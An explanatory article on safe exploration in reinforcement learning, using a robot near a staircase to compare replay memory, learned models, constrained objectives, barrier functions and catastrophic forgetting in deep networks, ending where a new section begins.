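# How reinforcement learning agents can use memory and learned models to avoid repeating unsafe events

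## The basic ideas of hazards, replay memory and learned models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. This is a problem where errors do damage, because an agent that starts without knowledge finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it. Research on safe exploration tries to reduce that damage. Two of its tools are memory, which keeps past accidents in the training data, and learned models, which predict the result of an action before the agent takes it.

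An unsafe event is an outcome that designers want to happen rarely or never, such as a collision. An unsafe event that must not happen even once is usually called a catastrophe.

### States, actions and the value of a move

For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels from a lift to a door across a landing marked out in squares. An open staircase runs along one side of the landing for five squares. The robot can move in four directions and loses 1 point for each move. If it falls down the stairs, it loses 100 points and the trip ends.

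This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of the problem. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it with a set of states s, a set of actions a, rewards r, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the floor is sometimes wet and the robot's sensors do not detect the water, the robot's description of its situation fails this condition, because two squares that look identical can carry different risks.

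A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent's aim is a high expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much a future hazard counts in the present decision. With γ = 0.9, a 100-point fall on the twentieth move from now counts as only about 13.5 points.

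The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, estimates the Q-function of the best possible policy by correcting a table of guesses after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the step size α sets how far each experience shifts the guess. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1 and all guesses start at zero. When the robot steps off the landing, the trip ends, so there is no future value to add and the entry for that move drops to 0.5 × (−100) = −50. A second fall from the same square lowers it to −75, and a third to −87.5. One fall is enough to make the move look worse than its alternatives, but the table has a separate entry for each square, so the robot may have to fall from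 all five before it learns to avoid falling.

A square beside the stairs is a danger state, meaning a state from which an unsafe event can follow within a few steps. Three of the four moves there are harmless, and the maximum in the formula picks one of those, so the possible fall does not lower the value of walking up to the edge. A fall lowers the value of earlier moves only when every available action ends in a fall. A robot that has begun to tip over is in such an irrecoverable state, because it has not fallen yet but no action will prevent the fall.

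### Learning from behaviour other than one's own

Agents have to try actions that look inferior to find out whether their value estimates are right. Under the common ε-greedy rule, an agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Q-learning is an off-policy method because it estimates the value of the best policy regardless of how the agent behaves while learning. An on-policy method estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random actions.

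Sutton and Barto compare the two on a grid with a cliff, where a step costs 1 point and a fall 100, with ε at 0.1. Q-learning found the shortest path, right along the edge, and kept falling off because of its random moves. Sarsa, the on-policy method, learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward during training. On the robot's landing the arithmetic is simple. A random move occurs one time in ten and points at the stairs one time in four, so each square along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall, and five squares carry about 12%. The policy that Q-learning has worked out is faultless once the random moves stop. Until then the robot falls on roughly one trip in eight. (If ε shrinks gradually, Sutton and Barto note, both methods end up on the short path.)

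Off-policy learning is still more useful than on-policy learning for avoiding repeated accidents, because it can use old data, including records of behaviour the agent gave up long ago.

### The replay buffer

Plain Q-learning uses each experience once and then discards it. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) calls this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, "such as those involving damages", are costly to obtain. Lin proposed experience replay, which stores each transition as a state, an action, the next state and the reward, and repeatedly presents the stored transitions to the learning algorithm as if they were new. The store is now called a replay buffer. Lin was motivated partly by safety, arguing that an agent that learns faster suffers less damage in a hostile environment.

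On the landing, the agent can learn from a single recorded fall more than once. Replaying that transition three times moves the guess from −50 to about −94 without another fall.

Lin also gave reasons to limit replay. It assumes that the environment's laws stay the same or change slowly, and repeating one experience too often can mislead the agent. In his example, an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and none the other 20%. An agent that has just escaped the penalty, and trains repeatedly on that outcome, comes to treat the action as harmless. So he replayed only recent experience, choosing from the last 100 sequences with a strong preference for the newest, and skipped transitions whose action the current policy would now rarely choose. Both rules make sense for learning speed, but they work against remembering accidents. Once an agent has learned to avoid the stairs, it produces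 no new falls, and the old ones drop out of the training data. This does little harm if the agent uses a table, but the old lesson can fade in a neural network, which most modern agents use instead.

### Learned models

An agent can also use its experience to learn a model, a function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. It can plan with the model by checking the predicted results of several actions before committing to one, or it can use the model as a source of extra training data. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) introduced Dyna, which uses the model for extra training data. At each real step in the Q-learning form of Dyna, the agent acts, observes the result, updates the Q-table, and records the result in the model. It then repeats a planning update some number of times. In each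 update, it picks a state and action, looks up the model's prediction, and applies the same Q-learning update as if the move had really happened.

Planning with a model can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. Sutton and Barto report that in a maze with 47 open squares, an agent without planning needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With 5 model-based updates per real step it needed about five episodes, and with 50 it needed three. The maze contained no hazards, so the experiment measured only learning speed. Its relevance to safety depends on Lin's argument that fewer real trials mean fewer real mistakes.

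The basic Dyna agent queries its model only about actions it has already tried, so the model cannot help the robot avoid its first fall down the staircase. Sutton's variant for changing environments does consider untried actions, but it initially assumes that they give zero reward and leave the state unchanged. It also adds a bonus for actions that the agent has not tried in a long time. This encourages useful exploration in a maze, but on the landing the agent would rate a step off the edge as harmless and increasingly attractive the longer it went untried.

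The effect of an error in the model depends on its direction. Sutton and Barto observe that if the model is too optimistic, the agent pursues the predicted reward and soon finds that it does not exist. If the model underestimates a hazard, the agent discovers the error by having an accident. A model that is too pessimistic can stay wrong for a very long time because the agent never goes where it could discover the error. For example, a robot whose model wrongly places a staircase in a flat corridor will always take a longer route.

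A model has to generalise from similar cases to predict a fall the agent has not experienced, and it may generalise badly. Lin's agents trained a small network to predict where enemies would move next, but its predictions were often wrong even after thorough training, partly because the enemies moved at random.

### Penalties and constraints

None of these methods determines how much a fall should matter. The simplest way to set this is with a penalty in the reward, like the 100 points above, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the floor is wet and each step along the edge carries a 1% chance of slipping down the stairs, so the robot falls on about one in twenty trips by the short route. The short route earns 10 points per trip before any penalty, and a detour earns 8. With a penalty of f points per fall, the short route is worth 10 − 0.05f. At f = 30 it is worth 8.5, which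 is still more than the detour, so the robot keeps taking it and keeps falling. The robot prefers the detour only once f exceeds 40, and the designer could not have known that threshold without knowing the slip rate.

The alternative is to state the acceptable amount of harm and let the algorithm find the penalty. VentureBeat (2019) quoted the AI company OpenAI's explanation in terms of collisions: the designer picks an acceptable collision rate at the beginning, and training adjusts the fine until the agent meets it. Formally, each step has a cost alongside its reward, and the task is to

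maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost and d is the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this constrained form as the main formalism for safe exploration. The usual method of solution brings in a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on cost that is never negative. The agent trains on the adjusted reward r − λc, where c is the cost of the step, while λ rises whenever measured cost exceeds d and falls when it is below. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, describes this Lagrangian approach as the most commonly used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning.

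Suppose the limit is one fall per hundred trips. The algorithm starts the penalty for falling, λ, at zero and, after every hundred trips, adds the number of falls above the limit. The short route produces about five falls per hundred trips, so λ rises by about 4 each time and reaches about 40 after a thousand trips, when the agent has fallen about fifty times. The algorithm therefore needs falls to learn how heavily to penalize them. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that the approach is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. That guarantee does not cover safety during training. Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 algorithm, is designed to make each policy update safe but requires more computation, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

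The limit d is also an average, and an optimal agent has an incentive to use all of it. On the wet landing, the best permitted policy takes the short route on one trip in five, which results in exactly one fall per hundred trips on average. If no fall is acceptable, the agent needs a different constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a safety condition to hold at every time step.

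### First, repeated and simulated encounters

Claims that a method lets agents "learn without accidents" often don't distinguish between three situations. An agent may meet a hazard for the first time, meet one that has already harmed it, or meet one only in a model or simulator, where nobody gets hurt.

Replay memory can help an agent avoid repeating an unsafe event. The agent can train on one stored fall fifty times, and designers can keep that fall in the training data for as long as they like. But the buffer cannot contain a fall that has not happened to the agent, unless designers add data from someone else's fall. A severe penalty does not solve this problem, because the agent has to incur the penalty to learn of it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) set out to stop agents from perpetually making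 the same mistakes, but conceded that preventing all catastrophes may not be feasible without extensive prior knowledge.

To avoid an unsafe event the first time, an agent needs either a model that generalises beyond its own accidents or outside knowledge. Outside knowledge can be a rule that forbids the edge squares, a simulator that already includes gravity, or a demonstration. Lin's agents could learn from a teacher's recorded examples, both good and bad. If a bad example records a real fall, the robot avoids the risk of falling to learn the same lesson, but whoever made the recording has already taken that risk.

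What counts as a first encounter depends on how the agent represents the world. The designer sees one staircase, but a table represents it as five unrelated squares, so the agent has five first encounters. A network that treats similar squares alike might need only one, and a network with experience of other staircases might need none, though there is no guarantee that it will treat the right squares as similar.

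Encountering a hazard in simulation uses computing time. In Lin's experiments, agents that died were "re-incarnated" with their networks intact, but physical robots have no such reset. Ray and colleagues pointed out that most training takes place in simulation, where safety concerns are minimal, but expected the difficulty of simulating things like human behaviour to push training into the real world. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test tasks, with the aim of developing algorithms that could, for example, let a self-driving car learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. A better replay buffer of the car's own crashes would not achieve this, because the aim includes avoiding the first crash.

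### Measuring exposure and harm

Four quantities show these differences. Exposure is the number of times an agent takes an action that can lead to an unsafe event, whether or not the event occurs. A violation is an unsafe event that actually occurs, and cumulative violations are the total over all of training. Violations per step is that total divided by the number of training steps, which allows comparison between runs of different lengths. The cost of the finished policy is its average cost per trip after learning has stopped.

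Luck can keep the number of violations from reflecting the robot's exposure to a hazard. If each step along the wet edge carries a 1% risk of a fall, the robot will complete thirty steps without falling about 74% of the time, so a record of zero violations is weak evidence of how it behaves.

The cost of the finished policy can mislead far more. Suppose that two robots each train for 100,000 trips of 40 steps on the wet landing. Robot A starts with no knowledge. It makes 20 edge steps per trip for the first 10,000 trips, 5 per trip for the next 20,000, and one every ten trips after that. Robot B starts with a rough warning about the stairs and makes one edge step every ten trips throughout. After training, A avoids the edge entirely, while B keeps its old habit. With a 1% slip rate the expected figures, all invented, are these:

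| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (edge steps in training) | 307,000 | 10,000 |
| Cumulative violations (falls in training) | 3,070 | 100 |
| Violations per 1,000 training steps | 0.77 | 0.025 |
| Finished policy: falls per 1,000 trips | 0 | 1 |

A comparison of the finished policies ranks A first, although a test of 1,000 trips might not distinguish them, since B would complete it without a fall more than a third of the time. But A fell 2,970 more times during training. Whether A's better policy was worth those extra falls depends on where the training took place and how long the robots will work afterwards. If A's falls happened in the real world, B would have to make nearly three million further trips before its total number of falls caught up with A's.

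## How many encounters are needed, and why deep networks need more

An agent that never forgets still has to discover which actions are dangerous, and an action that only occasionally does harm can look safe for a long time. For small problems, there are formulas for how long this can last, and they give a best case to compare deep networks against. Deep networks can forget what they have learned about a hazard and then have to encounter it again.

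### Discarding an action at its first damage

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, begin with a multi-armed bandit, the simplest setting in reinforcement learning. There are no states, and the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions. After each choice, it receives a damage signal, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise. Action a does harm with a fixed probability μₐ that the agent does not know. In the strict version of the problem, any action with μₐ above zero is unsafe.

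In the strict version, the agent keeps a list of candidate actions, picks from it, and permanently removes an action the first time it does damage. A safe action never does damage, so the agent never removes one by mistake.

To find the expected exposure, let N be the expected number of uses before the agent strikes off an action with damage probability μ. The agent always uses the action once, and with probability 1 − μ nothing happens and it is back where it started. So N = 1 + (1 − μ)N, which gives N = 1/μ. Adding up the unsafe actions gives the bound

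expected exposure ≤ Σ 1/μₐ

It is an upper bound because the agent may stop before it has found all of them.

If an agent has three unsafe actions with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and removes each one from its list once it causes damage, it uses them 2, 10 and 100 times on average, or 112 times in total. It suffers damage at most three times, once for each action. The action that does harm least often accounts for 100 of the 112 uses. The number of uses also varies widely. That action has a 37% chance of still being on the list after 100 uses and a 5% chance after 300. If the list also includes seven safe actions and the agent picks uniformly at random, Castellano and colleagues' bound on the expected time to find all three unsafe actions is about 1,270 choices.

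This result is unusual because exposure stops growing: one instance of damage is enough to show that an action can cause it. Bandit research normally measures regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. Regret grows without limit because telling two similar payoffs apart takes ever more trials.

*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of the work, acknowledged that the bound has a practical weakness because it depends on damage probabilities that nobody knows in advance. An action that does harm once in a million uses has an expected exposure of a million. The agent also never gets confirmation that an action is safe, and has only a list of actions that have not done harm yet.

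The rule is severe as well, because it forbids any action with any risk at all, and on a wet floor that could be every action the robot has. Castellano and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version that tolerates damage up to some rate μ. One damage no longer settles the matter. Instead, the agent compares how well an action's record fits a damage rate of μ with how well it fits a slightly lower rate, μ − ε, and strikes the action off when the first fits better by a factor of 1/α. Here α caps the chance of discarding an action whose rate is at or below μ − ε. The expected number of uses of each unsafe action is at most

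1 + log(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε)

where kl measures how easy it is to tell the two rates apart. With a tolerated rate of 10%, an ε of 5 percentage points and an α of 5%, this comes to about 146 uses, against 10 for an action with a 10% damage rate under the strict rule. An action just over the limit could do damage about 15 times before the agent dropped it. Tolerating some harm makes the harm that the agent needs for learning larger, because it now has to estimate a rate.

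### Damage that arrives several steps later

In most real tasks the harm comes some time after the mistake. A robot that steps off the landing first tips and then falls, and it has to learn that the step was the mistake. Castellano and colleagues handle this with a barrier function B(s, a), which is always either 0 or minus infinity. It is 0 if the agent can still carry on without any risk of damage after taking action a in state s, and minus infinity if every way of carrying on has some chance of ending in damage, however small.

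The agent starts with B at 0 everywhere, so it presumes that everything is safe. After each move from s to s′, with damage signal d, it applies the update

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′)

If the move did no damage, the middle term is log 1, which is 0. If it did, the term is log 0, which is minus infinity. The last term is minus infinity only when the agent has already ruled out every action in the next state. Nothing can bring an entry back from minus infinity, so observing damage once rules out the action permanently. By contrast, in the earlier example of ordinary Q-learning, one fall lowered the robot's estimate for a step to −50, but a large enough reward on the other side could still have outweighed it. The barrier is also independent of reward, so the agent can learn it first and then run Q-learning over the remaining actions.

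Suppose that stepping off the edge of the landing always puts the robot in the tipping state, where all four actions end in a fall. The first time it steps off, the update leaves the entry for that step at 0, because the step did no damage and the robot has not yet ruled out any of the four actions that follow. The robot then tries one of the four, falls, and rules that action out. It needs four falls to rule out all of them. On its fifth step off the edge, the last term of the update is minus infinity, so the robot rules out the step, but only a moment before it falls for the fifth time. If it had stored one of its earlier steps in a replay buffer, it could have replayed that step after the fourth fall and avoided the fifth.

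Castellano and colleagues define the lag L as the longest wait between an unsafe action and the damage it may cause. L is 1 in this example. Each additional step of delay adds another layer of irrecoverable states, and the agent has to rule out the layer nearest the damage before it can recognise the one behind it. The lag appears directly in their bound on the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe combination of state and action:

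(L + 1) · |S||A|/ρ · log(|S||A| + 1)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is a lower limit on the probability of any transition that can happen at all. Large problems, rare outcomes and long delays all push the number up.

For a wet landing with 30 squares, a tipping state, four actions and a 1% chance of slipping, the bound is about 120,000 samples. Castellano and colleagues use the same figure as the bound on exposure because they treat every sample as if it were unsafe. They call the result "admittedly loose", and it is clearly loose for the landing. Once the robot has ruled out the tipping state, it needs only about 500 more trials, on average, to find that all five steps along the edge can make it slip.

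The proof also assumes a small, finite problem in which the agent can sample any action in any state at any time. A simulator allows this, but nobody can place a real robot in mid-fall to test its four actions, and the robot can only reach the far end of the staircase by walking past the near end. The proof also requires the environment to stay the same. If somebody puts a gate across the stairs, the barrier will still forbid the squares beside the gate.

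A finite number of encounters can still be large. Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moved around a 5-by-5 room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its position, heading and steering into cells, which gave about 28,000 combinations of state and action, and trained the barrier for two million episodes. A Q-learning agent that used the finished barrier then reached its goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. One without it succeeded in 49 of 100 after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. This is a good result for the barrier if collisions during its two million training episodes did no harm. The agent with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle than it had to, possibly because one collision anywhere in a cell rules out that action for the whole cell.

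### Practising where a mistake is harmless

Castellano and colleagues accept that their method cannot avoid unsafe events during training, since it has no model of the environment and learns only from damage. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) specify how much outside knowledge an agent needs to avoid the first unsafe event. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. If the walker's movements have the same effect on both ropes, the walker can learn everything on the low rope that they would learn on the high one.

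Their algorithm needs four things in advance. It needs a set of moves that are safe from the start, a list of the moves that are immediately dangerous, and a lower limit τ on the probability of any outcome that can happen. It also needs a similarity function, which pairs each outcome of a practice move with its counterpart in the real setting and puts a limit Δ on how much their probabilities can differ:

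Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

T is the probability of reaching the next state, the sum runs over all next states s′, and α(s′) is the counterpart of s′. This α is unrelated to the step size or the error rate above. For the two ropes, Δ is zero.

The limit τ is needed because no finite amount of practice can rule out an arbitrarily rare accident. Suppose the designers lay a strip of the same wet tiles in the middle of a corridor, and know that if the robot can slip on them, it will do so on at least 1% of steps. A slippery floor then has less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed after about 460 steps. If the robot does slip, it learns that the edge of the stairs is unsafe by falling in the corridor instead of down the stairs.

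The algorithm plans an optimistic route to the goal. If every move on the route is already in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent practises moves similar to the ones in doubt. A move joins the safe set only when the agent has also established a safe way back, which keeps the agent out of both irrecoverable states and harmless places it could never leave.

In two small simulated worlds, this algorithm reached no unsafe states. Three standard exploration methods without the safety restriction averaged between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states in the first world and between 83 and 768 in the second. Roderick and colleagues had also given those three methods the similarity function, so that function alone was not enough to protect them. The algorithm avoided unsafe states by refusing every move it had not yet shown to be safe, and simpler methods with the same restriction also reached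 none.

The similarities in these worlds were correct because the researchers built them in. On the landing, somebody has to know that the corridor tiles are as slippery as the ones by the stairs. If the corridor tiles are slightly drier than assumed, the guarantee fails and the first fall can happen on the stairs.

### How a network forgets a hazard

All of these guarantees depend on a separate record for each combination of state and action. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many possible states for separate records, so it needs a neural network instead. The best-known design, the deep Q-network (DQN), is Q-learning with a network in place of the table.

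A table entry keeps its value until the robot makes the same move again, but a network calculates every value from one shared set of weights θ. Training moves the weights so that the value of an experienced action comes closer to y, the same target as in Q-learning with a table:

θ ← θ + α (y − Q(s, a; θ)) ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The gradient ∇Q gives the direction in which to move each weight. The values of other states depend on the same weights, so they change too, even for states that no longer appear in the training data. This helps when what the network learns about one square also applies to its neighbours, but training on harmless squares can also undo what it learned about a dangerous one.

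Lipton and colleagues describe a cycle of learning and forgetting. An agent has some accidents, trains on them and learns to avoid the hazard, so examples of it become rarer in the training data. Further training then changes the agent's value estimates near the hazard, with nothing to correct them. Eventually the dangerous action looks attractive again, the agent takes it, and the new accident restarts the cycle. They compare the agent to a self-driving car that would have to hit a few pedestrians periodically to keep avoiding them the rest of the time.

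They built a very small problem, called Adventure Seeker, to show the loop in isolation. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. Its position s is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. At each turn the player moves left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), with some noise:

s′ = s + 0.01a + η, where η is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01

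The reward at each turn is the player's position, s, so higher positions give more reward. If the position goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off and the episode ends in a catastrophe.

The danger at the top is limited to the last few hundredths of the hill. At s = 0.97, moving right has a 2.3% chance of causing a fall, and moving left about 0.003%. At 0.9, the risk is negligible either way. A player that climbs to about 0.9 and turns back whenever it goes higher can therefore collect about 0.9 points per turn almost indefinitely. A player that always moves right from the middle of the hill falls off after about 50 turns, with about 37 points.

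The task is easy because the best policy is a single threshold, with the agent moving right below it and left above it. Lipton and colleagues' DQN, with one hidden layer of 128 units, quickly found a good policy and stopped falling. With continued training, it collapsed into always moving right and kept dying periodically. They attribute this to the shape of the reward. The reward rises with height everywhere a careful player still goes, so a network trained only on that part of the hill can easily extend the trend to the edge.

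Adventure Seeker was designed to produce the problem, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. However, the same researchers found a similar pattern in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures per turn.

### A hundred falls in a buffer of a million

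A hazard can quickly disappear from training when an agent learns from replayed experience. Suppose an agent has recorded 100 transitions that ended in a fall. Its replay buffer holds a million transitions, and each training update uses a random batch of 32. An Atari agent in an experiment described below used the same buffer and batch sizes. While all 100 falls are in the buffer, each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a fall, so about one batch in 313 contains one.

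An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest transition whenever a new one arrives. A million steps after the last fall, the buffer contains no falls, and no batch will include one until the agent falls again. With one update per step, training will have used each fall about 32 times before it is deleted. A buffer ten times the size would not raise that number, because each fall would stay ten times as long but be sampled a tenth as often.

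Keeping everything avoids the sudden loss, but the falls still become scarce:

| Buffer | Falls as a share of the data | Batches with at least one fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million transitions, falls still stored | 0.01% | 1 in 313 |
| 1 million transitions, falls deleted | 0 | none |
| Nothing ever deleted, 10 million transitions | 0.001% | about 1 in 3,125 |
| Nothing ever deleted, 100 million transitions | 0.0001% | about 1 in 31,250 |

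As the store grows from 1 million to 10 million transitions, training draws a fall about 7,400 times. Between 10 million and 100 million, it draws a fall about as many times, but these draws are spread over ten times as many updates, each of which can push the values near the edge in the wrong direction. Lipton and colleagues make the more general point that states the agent no longer visits become a vanishing part of the data, whether training uses only the newest experience, a recent window or the entire past.

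To compensate for the scarcity of falls, Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophes more often in their toy problems, but this did no better than the standard DQN. The result suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. Earlier research had found that Q-learning with a network or similar approximation can oscillate or diverge, and more examples of the final step before a fall may not fix that. Lipton and colleagues concluded that an agent needs a warning about the states leading up to the accident, which their separate fear model provides.

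### Forgetting without a replay buffer

Agents without a replay buffer also forget, even though they have no stored data to lose, as an experiment on the Atari game Pong shows. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) counted it as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle entered a strip at the bottom of the screen. Entering the strip does no harm in normal Pong, so the rule only tested whether an agent could learn to avoid something. A person, and later a classifier trained on that person's decisions, blocked each attempt to enter the strip, and the agent received a penalty for trying.

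For comparison, Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that got the penalty but no blocking after an initial period of human oversight. The penalty exceeded the most an agent could earn in an episode, so entering the strip was never worth it. The agent learned to avoid the strip most of the time, but its catastrophe rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

They suspected two causes. The agent was an A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a type that learns a probability for each action and draws its moves at random from those probabilities. An action that it considered very bad would therefore still come up occasionally. The other possibility was forgetting. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the blocked agent attempted a catastrophe with and without random draws, and with learning either continuing or switched off by setting the learning rate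 to zero. The figures are attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets:

| Policy | Learning continues | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic (random draws) | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic (always the most probable action) | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Random draws explain only a small part of the problem. While learning continued, the deterministic agent attempted the catastrophic action in about one episode in 13, compared with one in 83 for the stochastic agent. Switching off learning cut the stochastic agent's rate to a quarter of its previous level and the deterministic agent's to zero. Saunders and colleagues also found that, after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. With several actions to choose from, 0.3 can be enough to make an action the most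 likely one. A deterministic agent then takes it every time, which may explain its higher rate.

Saunders and colleagues read this as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. It certainly shows that the attempts came from continued changes to the weights. It is less clear whether the old lesson faded gradually or whether individual updates simply jolted the policy, and the table cannot distinguish these. In either case, deletion from a buffer was not responsible. A3C learns from its latest stretch of play, 20 steps at a time in this experiment, and then moves on. (The agent with the million-transition buffer and batches of 32 was a different one, which Saunders and colleagues used for Space Invaders.)

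Under the discard rule, an agent with perfect memory suffers damage only once for each unsafe action. The stochastic Pong agent would keep attempting unsafe actions about 12 times per thousand episodes for as long as it trained, and each attempt would have been a catastrophe without the blocking.

Freezing the weights is a poor solution because the agent can no longer improve at its task, and a robot could not learn about a staircase in a new building. Freezing also preserves whatever the network contains at that moment, so a Pong agent frozen at the wrong time would keep its 0.3.

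### Tests on newer algorithms

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists continual learning, the ability to learn tasks one after another, among the major unsolved problems of machine learning. It also notes that no one has yet quantified how task similarity affects forgetting in reinforcement learning.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of the buffer's role. It trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four different angles, with 500,000 steps on each angle before moving to the next, and compared three algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy and discards its data after each round of training. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy and had a replay buffer of a million transitions. The third, Drama, learns a world model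 and trains a PPO agent inside it.

PPO and Drama lost most of their ability at the first angle soon after training moved to the second. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the buffer explains the delay, and the timing fits. The buffer filled at step 1 million and then began to delete data from the first task. By step 1.25 million it had lost the oldest half of that data, presumably including most of the car's early crashes. The remaining first-task data still made up a quarter of the buffer, far more than the hundredth of a percent in the example with the falls.

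The networks had enough capacity to learn all four angles. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the angles at random throughout training, all three algorithms reached about the same success rates as when they learned each angle separately. Adding elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, helped PPO only a little. Between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole sequence, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.904 without it and 0.764 with its best setting.

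In this experiment, training inside a learned model gave Drama no visible protection against forgetting, which casts some doubt on the idea that such a model can replace memory. A model can rehearse an old situation only if it can still generate it. The evidence is limited, with three runs for Drama and five for each of the others. The experiment also measured forgotten skills rather than crashes, since its success rates do not distinguish a car that crashed while trying to park from one that ran out of time.

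Some designers delete old unsafe cases on purpose. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a method for training language models that reason step by step, stores the beginning of each chain of reasoning that turned unsafe, so that the model can practise recovering from it. The store has a fixed capacity and drops its oldest entries, because mistakes made by an earlier version of the model may no longer resemble those of the current one. Lin had a similar reason for replaying only recent experience. But this store accepts only unsafe cases, so old failures are removed only when enough new ones replace them, whereas a long period of good behaviour would push them out of an ordinary replay buffer.

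## Keeping hazards in memory with danger buffers and fear models

An accident that makes up one transition in ten thousand has little influence on a network that trains on random samples. The mildest remedy is to replay some experiences more often than others. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, favoured the transitions that their network predicted worst. They measured this with the temporal-difference error δ, the term in square brackets in the Q-learning formula, which is the gap between the target and the current estimate. Each stored transition i has a priority pᵢ, equal to the size of its last error plus a small constant, and training draws it with probability

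P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

The sum runs over the whole buffer. An α of 0 gives uniform random sampling, and Schaul and colleagues used 0.6 for this version. New transitions enter with the highest priority so far, so the agent is likely to train on a new fall soon after it happens.

The earlier buffer holds a million transitions, 100 of which are falls. If the error is 50 for a fall that the network has not yet learned and 0.1 for an ordinary move, training draws each fall about 42 times as often as an ordinary move. One batch in 8 then contains a fall, compared with one in 313 under random sampling.

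Oversampling also distorts what the network learns. If an action causes a slip 1% of the time and training replays the slips far more than the safe steps, the action looks much worse than it is. Schaul and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by a weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions and β rises from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. At β = 1 the correction cancels the extra emphasis completely, because a transition that comes up 42 times as often has a forty-second of the effect each time. In the example, a fall pulls on the network about nine times as hard as under random sampling at the start of training, and no harder at the end.

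Prioritised replay improved DQN's performance on 41 of 49 Atari games. The median score rose from 48% to 106% of the gap between random play and a human player. However, Schaul and colleagues measured scores, and prediction error is a poor measure of danger once an agent has learned the hazard. A fall ends the trip with the same penalty every time, so a network can learn its value almost exactly. If the error for falls drops to 0.01 while the error for ordinary moves stays at 0.1, only one batch in about 1,240 contains a fall, about a quarter as often as without priorities.

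The priorities can also be out of date. Training recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition, so if later updates make the fatal step look attractive again, the fall keeps its low priority until training happens to sample it. Schaul and colleagues suggest a bonus for transitions that have gone a long time without replay, which would help. They also tried favouring pleasant surprises over unpleasant ones, with inconclusive results, but this would be worse for safety because the agent would replay harmful events less often.

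Researchers still use the method for rare hazards. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car on recorded traffic, where dangerous moments are rare, and used a form of prioritised replay to sample high-risk events more often. Their agent's separate cost signal combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. A priority based on the size of such a cost would not fade as the agent learned, whereas one based on errors in predicting the cost would.

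### Reserving room for old experience

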